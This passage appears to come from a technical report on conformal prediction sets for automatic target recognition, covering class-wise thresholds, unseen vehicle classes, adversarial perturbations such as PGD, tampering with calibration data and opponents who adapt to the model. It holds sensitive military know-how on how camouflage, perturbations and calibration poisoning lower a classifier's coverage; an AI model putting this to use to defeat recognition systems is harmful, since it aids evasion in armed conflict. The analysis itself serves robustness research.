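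Kasa and Taylor tried separate thresholds on the same collection and got a different result. With ResNet-152 and the threshold score, the sets averaged only 12.66 labels, and class-average coverage was 67.6%, above 50.5% but far below 90%. They attribute this to the large variance that comes with tiny calibration and test sets. But the guarantee holds on average for each species, so variance alone should not lower an average over a thousand of them. A likelier explanation is that their thresholds stayed finite for species with too few examples. If a species has one calibration image and its score becomes the threshold, the next image scores at or below it only half the time. With APS, separate thresholds gave class-average coverage of 98.3% and sets of about 643 labels.

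One of Ding and colleagues' methods averages each class's own threshold with the common one. With 99% of the weight on the class's own threshold, the prediction sets shrank from 780 labels to 7.6. For rare species, the method first replaces the infinite threshold with 1, the highest possible score. Averaging in a little of the common threshold then brings it just below 1, which is enough to drop labels with a probability near zero. The guarantee for overall coverage weakens to 80%, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

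Their other method divides each label's softmax probability by how common the label was in training, so that rare labels need less evidence. This kept the 90% overall guarantee with sets averaging 2.57 labels, and cut the number of species with coverage of 50% or less from 421 to 180. But both guarantees apply to the old mix of classes, so neither protects a user whose opponent changes that mix.

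Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared set sizes on 330 of the species that have enough images to measure. To reach 95% coverage averaged across classes, a separate threshold for each class needed 263 labels per set, while their weighted method needed 4.4 when combined with the score that favours rare labels. Separate thresholds need larger sets because they protect every class instead of the average class.

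A target list with ten classes would be much easier to handle than one with 1,081 species. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend a separate threshold for each label when there are many calibration examples relative to the number of labels. A military user could probably collect enough pictures of common vehicles, but the few classes that the opponent keeps hidden would be difficult.

### How many field labels class-wise coverage needs

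Per-class thresholds set on old data fail when the appearance of a class changes. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared them with a single threshold set on old data, under several shifts and with a 90% coverage target.

- When a system that recognises human actions met people it had not seen before, separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst class from 69.9% to 77.2%.
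- When the same kind of system met a different collection, recorded with other sensors, coverage in the worst class was 0% with a single threshold and 0.1% with separate ones. Overall coverage was about 50% either way.
- When an image classifier went from sketches to photographs of the same 345 categories, separate thresholds raised the worst class from 45.6% to 61.7%. Average coverage in the weakest tenth of the classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the sets grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9.

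They conclude that the user can't predict from the old thresholds alone which of these outcomes to expect. Unlabelled field pictures aren't enough either without some assumption about the shift, as the disguised buses illustrated. The user needs labelled field examples of every class.

Their method computes new thresholds from such examples, with 95% confidence that all the thresholds are high enough. The highest finite threshold it can set for a class is the highest score among that class's m new examples. This is too low only if all m examples fall among the best-fitting 90% of the class, which has probability 0.9^m. The method keeps this probability below 0.05 divided by twice the number of classes. For 60 classes, that takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer, its threshold is infinite and its label goes into every prediction set.

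By the formula of Han, Qu and colleagues, the three vehicle classes need 46 labels each. If air-defence vehicles make up 5% of what the sensor sees, finding 46 of them means identifying about 920 field targets. The minimum of nine given earlier is much smaller because it guarantees only 90% coverage on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn.

At that point the thresholds are finite but still high. With 60 classes and 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary separate thresholds on the same labels, and with 149 labels per class they were still 2.25 times as large. Han, Qu and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed per class grows with the logarithm of the number of classes and with the inverse square of the permitted error in the threshold, so halving that error takes four times as many labels.

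A few new labels can also be worse than many old ones. In the test with new people, ordinary separate thresholds set from 19 new labels per class gave 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth of the classes, compared with 79.3% for the old thresholds. The new thresholds began to give higher coverage than the old ones at about 42 labels per class.

### Targets that are not on the list

As with the uncatalogued decoys, coverage for an unseen class is zero at any threshold. If 15% of field targets belong to unseen classes and the prediction sets cover 90% of the others, overall coverage is 0.85 × 90%, or 76.5%. Neither repair helps, because both need calibration examples of every class in the field.

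New classes reduce coverage even without an adversary. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that if the prediction set contains only labels seen so far, coverage can't exceed one minus the probability that the next label is new. In their example, the next label is new half the time, so a method with a 90% target achieves at most 50% coverage.

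A vehicle type absent from training can still produce a confident prediction set. Softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the known labels, so a new air-defence vehicle on a truck chassis may get 0.95 for "truck". In *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*, Han, Xu and Guan (2024) simulate a case that shows why. Two known classes differ in only one feature. A third class, absent from training, matches one of them in that feature but differs from both in a second feature. The second feature doesn't help separate the known classes, so training doesn't reward using it, and the classifier will assign members of the third class to the known class they resemble.

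Researchers on automatic target recognition have worked on this problem for at least a decade under the name "open-set recognition". *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (Scherreik and Rigling, 2015) used infrared pictures of wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, and left whole classes out of training to test whether a recogniser would reject them. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) found that existing algorithms still assumed the same classes in training and use, and were not robust to new ones, so it added a module that detects unknown classes. To help operators judge whether to believe a classifier's label, *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (Warner and Patel, 2024) compared this type of module with an older method on satellite images of ships, and found that the module identified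 unknown imagery better.

New emitters raise the same difficulty, and an opponent can introduce one by using a different radio link or a wartime reserve mode. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) formally defines the task for drone radio signals. The classifier must identify the known classes correctly and label any class absent from training "unknown".

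Conformal prediction has been applied to this problem only recently. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) built prediction sets for radar images, including cases with unknown classes, using only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. They describe the sets as containing the true target at an error rate the user chooses. For a vehicle outside the known classes, this can hold only if the sets have some way to represent "unknown".

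### Empty sets and outlier flags

Xie and colleagues add a placeholder label, called a joker, that stands for any class not yet seen. For each new case, the method tests whether the label could be new and includes the joker in the prediction set unless the test rules that out. The test is related to an old method that uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species. If 200 intercepted signals include 10 types heard only once, the estimated chance that the next signal is a new type is about 5%.

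This restores the coverage guarantee only if new classes keep appearing at the same rate as before, and the first use of a wartime reserve mode breaks that condition.

Han, Xu and Guan make a weaker assumption, citing network attackers who invent new intrusions as one reason for it. They allow the proportions of the known classes to change and any number of unseen classes to appear, as long as the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same. Their method trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the labelled examples and the unlabelled field data, which it treats as a separate class. A label's score then reflects how typical the input is of that class compared with the field data as a whole. In the simulated case above, the neglected feature now helps the forest because it distinguishes inputs in unseen classes from all the labelled examples.

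For each class, the method compares the input's score with those of the training examples of that class and keeps the label unless the input looks very atypical of the class. An input that fits no class gets an empty set. The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α in each known class, or 80% for α = 0.1, and Han, Xu and Guan report that actual coverage is usually close to 1 − α or above. No method can guarantee an empty set for every input from an unseen class, because a perfect disguise, like the bus bodies, makes the input look the same as one from a known class.

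An empty set can have causes other than a new type of vehicle. A tank disguised by netting may fit no class either, and the ordinary threshold score can return an empty set when the classifier is merely unsure. The operator can't tell from the empty set alone whether the cause is a new vehicle, a known one in disguise or a bad picture.

Some systems put a separate detector in front of the classifier. *Dynamic and Open-Set RF Fingerprinting and Localization in Crowded Indoor Environments* (2026) describes such a system for identifying individual radio transmitters. The detector learns only from legitimate devices, so it needs no examples of intruders. It adds up evidence over a sequence of measurements, so it can reject a transmitter that looks only slightly odd in each one. It passes the accepted sequences to the classifier.

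Such a detector's false alarms use up part of the permitted error. If it wrongly rejects 4% of known targets and the prediction sets miss 6% of them, up to 10% of known targets are left without their true label. When new classes are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are of a new type and the detector catches them all. At a 4% false alarm rate, it also rejects about 39 of the 980 known targets, so only about a third of the alarms are for targets of the new type.

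Once analysts have identified the new type, they can add it to the list and retrain the classifier. If each label has its own threshold, the new label appears in every prediction set until they have collected the minimum number of calibration examples for it.

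## Deliberate perturbation of inputs

An opponent can also leave the mix of targets alone and alter each input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. In the most studied form, a program adds a faint pattern to a digital photograph. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives the true label a much lower probability.

### The perturbation budget

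An attacker who could alter an image without limit could replace a picture of a tank with one of a bus. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the maximum distance allowed between the original input and the altered one. A colour photograph is a list of brightness values, three per pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Researchers measure distance in two main ways.

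- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may move every value by up to 8 steps.
- The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.125 pays for a change of about 0.6 steps to every value, or for larger changes to fewer values.

These example budgets are far apart. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about 14 times 0.125.

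The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which requires access to the network's internals. For each brightness value, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering it would reduce the probability of the true label. The attacker then moves every value slightly in that direction, brings the picture back within the budget if it has exceeded it, and repeats these steps, for example 100 times.

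Tiny changes have a large effect because they all shift the log-odds in the same direction. Suppose moving any one value by 8/255 in its harmful direction lowers the log-odds of "tank" by 0.002, and the classifier starts with a probability of 0.95 for "tank", which is a log-odds of 2.94. Moving all 3,072 values lowers the log-odds by 6.14, to −3.2, which is a probability of 0.04. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and the probability would typically stay between 0.94 and 0.96.

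In the running example, the threshold is 0.82, and the perturbation raises the score of the tank's true label from 0.05 to 0.96, which removes it from the prediction set. A competent attacker never adds a true label to a set, so the coverage lost equals the share of targets whose true labels are removed. If no perturbation within the budget can raise a score by more than M, only targets that scored between 0.82 − M and 0.82 can lose their true labels. With M = 0.10 and 4% of targets in that band, coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points. For an ordinary network, M can be close to 1, as the tank's increase of 0.91 shows, and then nearly every covered target is at risk.

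### How this differs from covariate shift

An attacker who perturbs inputs lowers coverage within both clear and obscured views, even if the mix of views never changes. In the woods example, the opponent changed how often obscured views occurred without changing coverage within either group. Perturbation can look like covariate shift because a person would still call the altered picture a tank.

Weighting the calibration examples can't repair this, because natural photographs almost never contain such a pattern. The pattern also depends on the true label, since the attacker computes it to lower that label's probability. At calibration time, most pictures that the classifier gave a high probability of "truck" were trucks, but under attack most of them may be tanks.

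Calibration pictures and field pictures are still exchangeable if the same attacker alters both by the same procedure, as they were with the opponent who always covered 30% of its vehicles with nets. Some experiments on conformal prediction under attack alter both sets of pictures and others alter only the field pictures, so their results look contradictory to a reader who misses the difference.

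### A threshold from clean images

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) computed the threshold from unaltered images and attacked only the test images, as would happen to a user who calibrated before the opponent started. They used ResNets, the threshold score and a target coverage of 90%, and averaged results over 50 random splits into calibration and test images. Their datasets included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

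| Images | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 89.9% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 71.0% | 12.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 75.7% | 19.6% | 38.0% |

Severe loss of contrast did damage to a ResNet-50 comparable to that of the ImageNet perturbation, but the loss of contrast is easy to see. The perturbation would amount to a sixth of one brightness step if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture.

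On CIFAR-10, coverage under attack nearly equaled accuracy. The classifier's clean accuracy was almost 90%, so most prediction sets needed only one label, and a one-label set contains the true label exactly when the classifier's prediction is correct.

Coverage can also fall below accuracy. A different network, VGG-19, still classified 55% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its prediction sets contained the right class for only about 30%. VGG-19 was right on 93% of clean images, more than the 90% coverage target, so its threshold was probably very strict and many sets were probably empty, as with the camouflaged frigate.

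The attack works particularly well against the threshold score, because lowering the probability of the true label raises its score. An attacker who wants to cause errors therefore also pushes that score towards the threshold, without knowing where the threshold is or that the user has one.

### A threshold from attacked images

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the calibration and test images with the same method and budget. The attacked images are therefore exchangeable, so the guarantee applies, and coverage held. They describe this as the setting of Gendler and colleagues, but Gendler and colleagues calibrated on clean images.

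On clean images, the prediction sets averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. Under attack, with networks trained only on clean images, they grew to nearly all 10 and nearly all 100 labels, which made them useless. This happened with APS and RAPS at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and with Gendler and colleagues' robust method at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The sets grow because the threshold must be high enough to include the true label for 90% of the attacked calibration images. If the attack pushes the true label to the bottom of the ranking in most of them, a threshold that high also includes almost every other label.

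When an attack can defeat a network, calibrating on clean images gives small prediction sets that usually miss the true labels of attacked images, while calibrating on attacked images gives sets that contain the true label along with nearly every other label. An analyst who sees all ten possible labels in a set at least knows that the classifier is no help.

Adversarial training reduces the damage. Each training step generates new attacks on the training images and trains the network to label the altered images correctly. Liu and colleagues trained networks this way against the 8/255 budget and tested them with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They added two datasets, Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and CUB-200 (birds). The table gives coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

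| Images | Classes | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.3% (2.54) | 90.6% (3.10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 92.0% (14.29) | 90.5% (23.79) |
| Caltech-256 | 257 | 94.4% (23.73) | 91.4% (43.20) |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 91.9% (17.75) | 90.3% (37.37) |

Ten or twenty labels out of 100 is a large improvement on nearly all of them, but still a long list for an analyst. AutoAttack caused more classification errors than PGD (accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.8% under AutoAttack and 50.2% under PGD) but led to smaller prediction sets. This is likely because AutoAttack is designed only to make a wrong label rank first, so the true label often ranks close behind. An adversary who wants large sets would therefore choose a different attack from one who wants the top label to be wrong.

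Better accuracy under attack doesn't guarantee smaller prediction sets either. TRADES, a refinement of adversarial training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD from 28.5% to 32.1%, but the sets grew from 23.8 labels to 27.6. Liu and colleagues then designed a training method to reduce set size. It concentrates on images whose true label ranks near the top but not first, and it cut the Caltech-256 sets under PGD from 43.2 labels to 35.4.

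A larger perturbation budget makes prediction sets less precise even when coverage holds. On Caltech-256, the adversarially trained network's sets averaged 21.9 labels at 4/255, 43.2 at 8/255, 78.8 at 12/255 and 136.9 at 16/255, while coverage stayed between 89.7% and 92.7%. At 16/255, the average set held more than half of the 257 labels.

Each of these results requires the user to attack the calibration images exactly as the opponent will attack the field images. Liu and colleagues call this a limitation and leave unknown attackers to later work.

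### An attack other than the expected one

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested what happens when the user misjudges the attack's strength. They attacked the calibration images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the test images at budgets from 2/255 to 14/255, using a single-step gradient attack. The table shows coverage for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target. Each row is a network trained against attacks of a different strength.

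| Strength in training | Test attack 2/255 | Test attack 8/255 | Test attack 14/255 | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | about 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | about 4.4 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 to 3.0 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.3 to 1.8 |

In the middle column, the attack is as strong as expected, and every network covers about 90%. In the top two rows, coverage is above target when the attack is weaker than expected and below it when the attack is stronger, as one would expect. Coverage falls only about 5 points for an attack almost twice as strong, but the network without adversarial training achieves this only by including eight of the ten labels in every set.

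Qian and Xing derive an approximate formula for the coverage loss under weak attacks. It depends on the strengths of the calibration and test attacks, how steeply the true label's probability responds to a perturbation, and how many scores lie close to the threshold. The formula implies that a stronger calibration attack shifts the range of test attack strengths with acceptable coverage upwards without widening it. Results for the network without adversarial training are consistent with this. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255 after calibration at 8/255, and from 13/255 to 18/255 after calibration at 16/255.

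The bottom two rows don't fit the claim that coverage falls steadily as the test attack gets stronger. There the weakest attack lowers coverage the most, to 20 points below target. Qian and Xing say their results agree with the theory for all models, but don't discuss these rows. A plausible cause is a known weakness of training against single-step attacks, in which the network learns to recognise and rely on the traces that strong attacks leave, which are missing when the attack is weak.

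These two networks would also look like the best choice in a trial that used only the expected attack, because they cover 90% with by far the smallest sets. But an opponent who attacked more gently than the user planned for could lower their coverage by 20 percentage points.

### Limits on how far coverage can fall

A user who doesn't want to assume a particular attack needs a limit, M, on how much any perturbation within the budget can raise a score. Ordinary networks don't come with a useful limit, but two constructions provide one.

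Gendler and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which averages each label's score over many copies of the input with random noise added. They convert the average to the scale of the normal distribution, where an average score of 0.82 becomes 0.915. On this scale, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise a label's score by at most ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They set σ to twice ε, so this bound, M, is 0.5. In the running example, adding 0.5 to the threshold turns 0.915 into 1.415, which corresponds to an average score of 0.92. A label would then need an average probability of 0.08 to enter the set, instead of 0.18.

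Smoothing helps even if the user keeps the original threshold. With networks trained on noisy images, coverage under attack was 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell from 89.9% to 75.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7% to 61.0% on ImageNet. Gendler and colleagues caution that a more effective attack could reduce coverage further.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's design to limit how much an attack can raise a score. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. These networks have a constant of 1 by design, so moving the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 moves no output by more than 0.1. The score passes one output through an S-shaped curve whose steepness depends on a chosen temperature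 T, so an attack of size ε can raise it by at most M = ε/(4T). With T = 0.25, an attack of size 0.1 can raise a score by at most 0.1, and every true label that scored 0.72 or below before the attack stays in the set. The network processes each picture once, whereas Gendler and colleagues used up to 256 noisy copies.

Given M, the user can calculate how badly ordinary conformal prediction might do under attack. Gendler and colleagues proposed a formula for this, but Massena and colleagues found an error in its proof. The proof uses the same calibration examples to set the threshold and to estimate an attack's effect on it, so the resulting limit can be too optimistic. Massena and colleagues' corrected procedure needs a separate evaluation set.

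1. Compute the threshold from the calibration examples as usual.
2. For each fresh labelled example, add M to the score of the true label and check whether it still passes.
3. Take the share that passes and lower it to allow for sampling error.

If 4,000 of 5,000 fresh examples pass, the guaranteed coverage is about 77% at the 99.99% confidence level that Massena and colleagues use. The procedure gives such a figure for every budget ε at once, and the guarantee holds for any attack algorithm. The user can plot guaranteed coverage against ε to find the budget at which it becomes unacceptable. The prediction sets stay the same size. The procedure works only for networks with a known Lipschitz constant and for perturbations measured in ℓ2 distance.

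Certified robust sets instead raise the threshold by M, so that a true label that would have passed before the attack still passes after it. This guarantees that the set contains the true label with at least 90% probability, whatever algorithm the attacker uses and however inaccurate the classifier is. The guarantee assumes that the field input was exchangeable with the calibration examples before the attack, and that the attacker moved it by no more than ε in the stated distance. Gendler and colleagues stress that coverage may be lost if either assumption fails. Qian and Xing saw this in a preliminary trial on CIFAR-100, where the smoothed sets did not maintain coverage against an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255.

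The certificate also makes prediction sets larger when nobody attacks, because it always raises the threshold. With an ordinary network not trained on noise, the certified sets of Gendler and colleagues averaged 9 of the 10 CIFAR-10 labels. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of only 0.02, the sets of Massena and colleagues contained 111 labels each, while the best competing method returned all 1,000.

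### Small changes to every target, large changes to a few

A perturbation budget assumes that every target changes a little and none changes a lot. The total variation bound assumes that a known share of targets may change completely while the rest do not change. Neither assumption fits a battlefield where haze affects every picture and nets hide one vehicle in twenty.

The Lévy-Prokhorov distance combines the two. Two distributions are close under it if one can pair their cases so that at most a share ρ of the pairs differ by more than ε. *Conformal Prediction Under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) applies this distance to prediction sets, and Massena and colleagues describe the work as extending robustness to global perturbations.

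The effect on coverage follows in two steps. Suppose that for all but a share ρ of targets the true label's score has risen by at most M. Any of those targets that scored at or below the threshold minus M is still covered. In the worst case the remaining share ρ consists entirely of targets that used to be covered and no longer are. So

coverage in the field ≥ share of calibration-time scores at or below (threshold − M) − ρ.

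This resolves the haze example, in which no target crossed the threshold but the total variation bound guaranteed only 30% coverage. The haze raised scores by at most 0.03. If 1% of targets scored between 0.79 and 0.82 at calibration time, setting M = 0.03 and ρ = 0 guarantees 89% coverage. If nets also hide 5% of the vehicles, ρ is 0.05 and the guarantee falls to 84%. To keep 90% coverage, the user would compute the threshold for 95% coverage and add 0.03 to it.

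The user has to get ρ and M from outside the calibration data, as with total variation. An intelligence analyst may be able to estimate how many vehicles carry nets, but estimating how much haze raises a network's scores requires pictures taken in haze.

### Tampering with the calibration set

An opponent who can influence the calibration data doesn't need to alter any field input. In the running example, ten calibration examples with the highest possible score raise the threshold to that score, so every set contains every label. Mislabelled pictures can do this, such as trucks recorded as launchers. Tampering can also lower the threshold. If the opponent hides the nine targets that would have scored above the threshold, and nine easy ones take their places, the threshold drops to what would have been the 81st smallest score and average coverage falls to 81%. The opponent can do this without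 access to the other side's computers, by not using nets and decoys while the other side collects its pictures. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies deliberate corruption of the data. One defence, by Scholten and Günnemann (2025), trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions, which limits how many models a few bad examples can affect.

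### Painted and heated vehicles

Someone who has to recognise real vehicles could object that crews do none of this. PGD requires access to the network's internals and control over every pixel in the image, including the sky. A crew controls only the surface of its vehicle, and whatever it paints must still work despite distance, viewing angle, weather and sensor noise.

Paint can also exceed the perturbation budgets. Suppose a ship's black bow and stern cover 2% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and lower the pixel values there by 0.5. The ℓ2 distance is about 27, more than 100 times the ImageNet budget of 0.25 used by Gendler and colleagues, so a certificate for that budget guarantees nothing about the painted ship. The paint may still do less harm than the invisible pattern, because it wasn't computed against the network and the size of a pixel change is a poor predictor of its effect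 on the score. Heating part of a vehicle likewise causes a large change in a small area of an infrared image.

The digital experiments show that coverage on clean images can be high even when there is almost no safety margin. They also apply directly if an opponent gains access to the image stream between the sensor and the classifier. They are suggestive at best for painted patterns, because the computed patterns in the Norwegian and RAND tests lost most of their effect on other networks or at a distance.

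A physical trial can measure how much coverage falls under one treatment. The most efficient design is to photograph each vehicle twice from the same position, once bare and once painted, and count how many true labels leave the prediction set and how many enter it. If the true label leaves the set for 12 of 60 vehicles and enters it for 2, coverage has fallen by 17 points, with a standard error of about 6. Sixty photographs of a single vehicle would not support that estimate, because they share one shape and one paint job. The trial should also repeat the pairs at several distances and in different weather, since a pattern that works at 50 metres may blur into grey at 500.

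A certificate covers every pattern within its perturbation budget, including those that nobody thought to paint for a trial. But certified prediction sets are small enough to use only at budgets far below the change that a coat of paint makes to the input.

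## Opponents who react to the model

An attacker who computes a pattern against a particular network chooses the change after seeing the model. Most of the earlier losses of coverage did not involve a deliberate response to the model. Snow changes field images whether or not anyone runs a classifier, and an army may hang nets over its launchers because its manual has always required it. In both cases, a fresh calibration set restores coverage until the weather or the manual changes. When an opponent reacts to the model, restoring coverage gives the opponent a reason to change again.

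### Drift, fixed strategies and responses

Let D(q) be the distribution of field cases while the user works with threshold q. The table shows how D(q) changes when the user recalibrates and the threshold rises from 0.82 to 0.88.

| Source of change | Example | Effect of the new threshold on D |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Snow falls, traffic grows | None |
| Fixed hostile strategy | Nets over 60% of vehicles, whatever happens | None |
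| Response | More netting on whatever keeps getting hit | D changes |

The difference matters for the following reasons.

1. The user recalibrates on examples collected under the old threshold, so the new threshold fits D(0.82).
2. Once the user switches to the new threshold, the field cases come from D(0.88).
3. Under drift or a fixed strategy, the two distributions are the same apart from whatever time has changed. Coverage returns to about 90%, as long as the drift is slow.
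4. Under a response, the higher threshold puts "launcher" back into the prediction sets, strikes on launchers resume, and the crews look for something that stops them. The user has calibrated for D(0.82) and now faces D(0.88).

The last step assumes that someone acts on the prediction sets and that the opponent notices. If a trial only records the classifier's output, the opponent has nothing to react to, so the trial measures coverage before any response.

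Suppose the crews add netting until the true label of a typical launcher scores just above 0.82. The user recalibrates on netted launchers and gets a threshold of 0.88, so the crews add more. This cycle can stop when extra netting would hurt the crews more than it helps them, for instance because the launcher can no longer drive off quickly. It can also continue until the threshold is so high that the prediction sets contain almost every label.

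### Whether recalibration settles down

Predictions are "performative" when they change what they predict, an idea that Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized mathematically in 2020. For example, a bank's lending rules affect who borrows and who repays. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the newest data, it may reach an equilibrium, where retraining on the data that the model influenced produces the same model. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when prediction sets can keep their coverage at this equilibrium.

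The answer depends on a number L, which measures how much the field distribution changes with the model. If the user replaces one model with another, the total variation distance between the two resulting field distributions is at most L times the distance between the models.

An invented example with decoys shows the effect of L. Each month the user assumes that the share of decoys among launcher-like objects is the same as the month before. The higher the assumed share, the more the user discounts these objects and the better decoys protect real launchers, so the opponent sets the actual share at 30% plus half the assumed share. L is then 0.5. Starting from an assumption of zero, the share goes 30%, 45%, 52.5%, 56.3%, and settles at 60%. If the opponent instead uses 6% plus nine tenths of the assumed share, L is 0.9. The share still settles at 60%, but it has only reached 39% after ten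 months.

Feedback also magnifies mistakes. If the user misjudges the opponent's fixed part by one point, the error at equilibrium is 1/(1 − L) points, which is 2 points for L = 0.5 and 10 points for L = 0.9. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the user needs about 4 times as much data as without feedback when L = 0.5, and 100 times as much when L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, in the worst case, no method that regularly excludes labels can avoid an increase of this order. In their simulations, keeping the excess error below 2 points took roughly 200 examples without feedback and 1,300 at L = 0.7.

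When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee 90% coverage at equilibrium for every opponent of that kind and still exclude any labels. Suppose one opponent always uses slightly more decoys than the user assumed, and another always uses slightly fewer. The first ends up using almost nothing but decoys, and the second almost none. The user can't tell from a limited number of labels which opponent they face, and a prediction set that leaves out a label will be right for one and wrong for the other. More data of the same kind won't solve this, so Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend making decisions depend less on the predictions, which lowers L.

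They also ran tests on credit-scoring data with simulated manipulation by the applicants. As the manipulation grew, the coverage of intervals calibrated on old data fell well below 90%, while their width hardly changed. Retraining until the system settled and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but made the intervals much wider.

This may not carry over well to a war. Thousands of loan applicants may settle into a pattern, but an army has reason to avoid one. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments, which for an army would mean trying several thresholds on the enemy and watching how it responds.

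Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a threshold so cautious that it makes no errors of the kind they want to limit, then lower it in small steps. They allow a step only if the error rate on current data, a margin for sampling error and a penalty add up to no more than the limit. The penalty is the size of the step multiplied by a fixed factor. With a 10% limit, a measured rate of 3%, a margin of 2% and a factor of 1, the user may lower the threshold by up to 0.05. The factor must be at least as large as the strength of the reaction, which Li and colleagues say is typically unknown and must be judged from knowledge of the field.

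The simulated loan applicants changed their features immediately. If an opponent took a month to react, each step would look safe when the user checked it, and the errors would appear after the user had taken the next step.

Similar feedback arises between cooperating systems. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats updated safety margins as a cause of shift in the scores.

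### Calibrating on the worst response

A user who can't wait for the opponent to settle can instead prepare for a list of possible responses. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) changes only how the threshold is computed.

1. List the responses the opponent might make, including no change at all. Each response is a rule that turns an input into an altered input, and it may involve chance.
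2. For each calibration example, compute the score of the true label after every listed response and keep the highest.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these worst scores as the threshold, with the same k as before.

If the label "launcher" scores 0.30 for a bare launcher, 0.60 for the same launcher parked among trucks and 0.75 under a net, its worst score is 0.75. Suppose the 90th smallest of the 99 worst scores is 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary scores. The set for the earlier tank picture then grows from two labels to three, adding "self-propelled gun", which has a probability of 0.12.

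The theorem states that, with probability at least 90%, the prediction set contains the true label under all the listed responses at once. The worst score depends only on the example and the list, so the worst scores of the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable. The proof of the ordinary guarantee therefore applies to them. If the new case's worst score is at or below the threshold, its true label stays in the set whichever listed response the opponent uses.

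The guarantee covers the whole list of responses at once, so it holds even if each crew picks whatever works best for its own vehicle. Computing a threshold for each response separately and using the highest gives a weaker guarantee. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for several digital attacks. The highest threshold covers an opponent who uses the same response for all its vehicles. With two possible responses, each may leave a different 10% of vehicles uncovered, and an opponent who chooses the response to suit each vehicle could then leave 20% uncovered.

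The theorem rests on assumptions that an army can break:

- The true label stays the same. A launcher inside a bus body is still a launcher, but an inflatable parked in its place is not. Csillag and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, though typical of research on strategic behaviour.
- Before any response, field vehicles are exchangeable with calibration vehicles. Sending more launchers to the front violates this.
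- The list does not depend on the threshold. Crews who hang just enough netting to pass the current threshold seem to violate this too, but the user can list the response to every possible threshold, which here means netting of every thickness.
- The list includes what the opponent really does. If 10% of vehicles get a treatment that nobody listed, the guarantee falls to 80%.

The guarantee is still marginal, so it doesn't ensure coverage for a rare class such as launchers, but Csillag and colleagues prove a class-conditional version that does. The user also has to produce the altered inputs. A short program can do this for a table of numbers, but vehicles require a simulator or a photograph of each vehicle under each treatment.

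### Students, spammers and sellers

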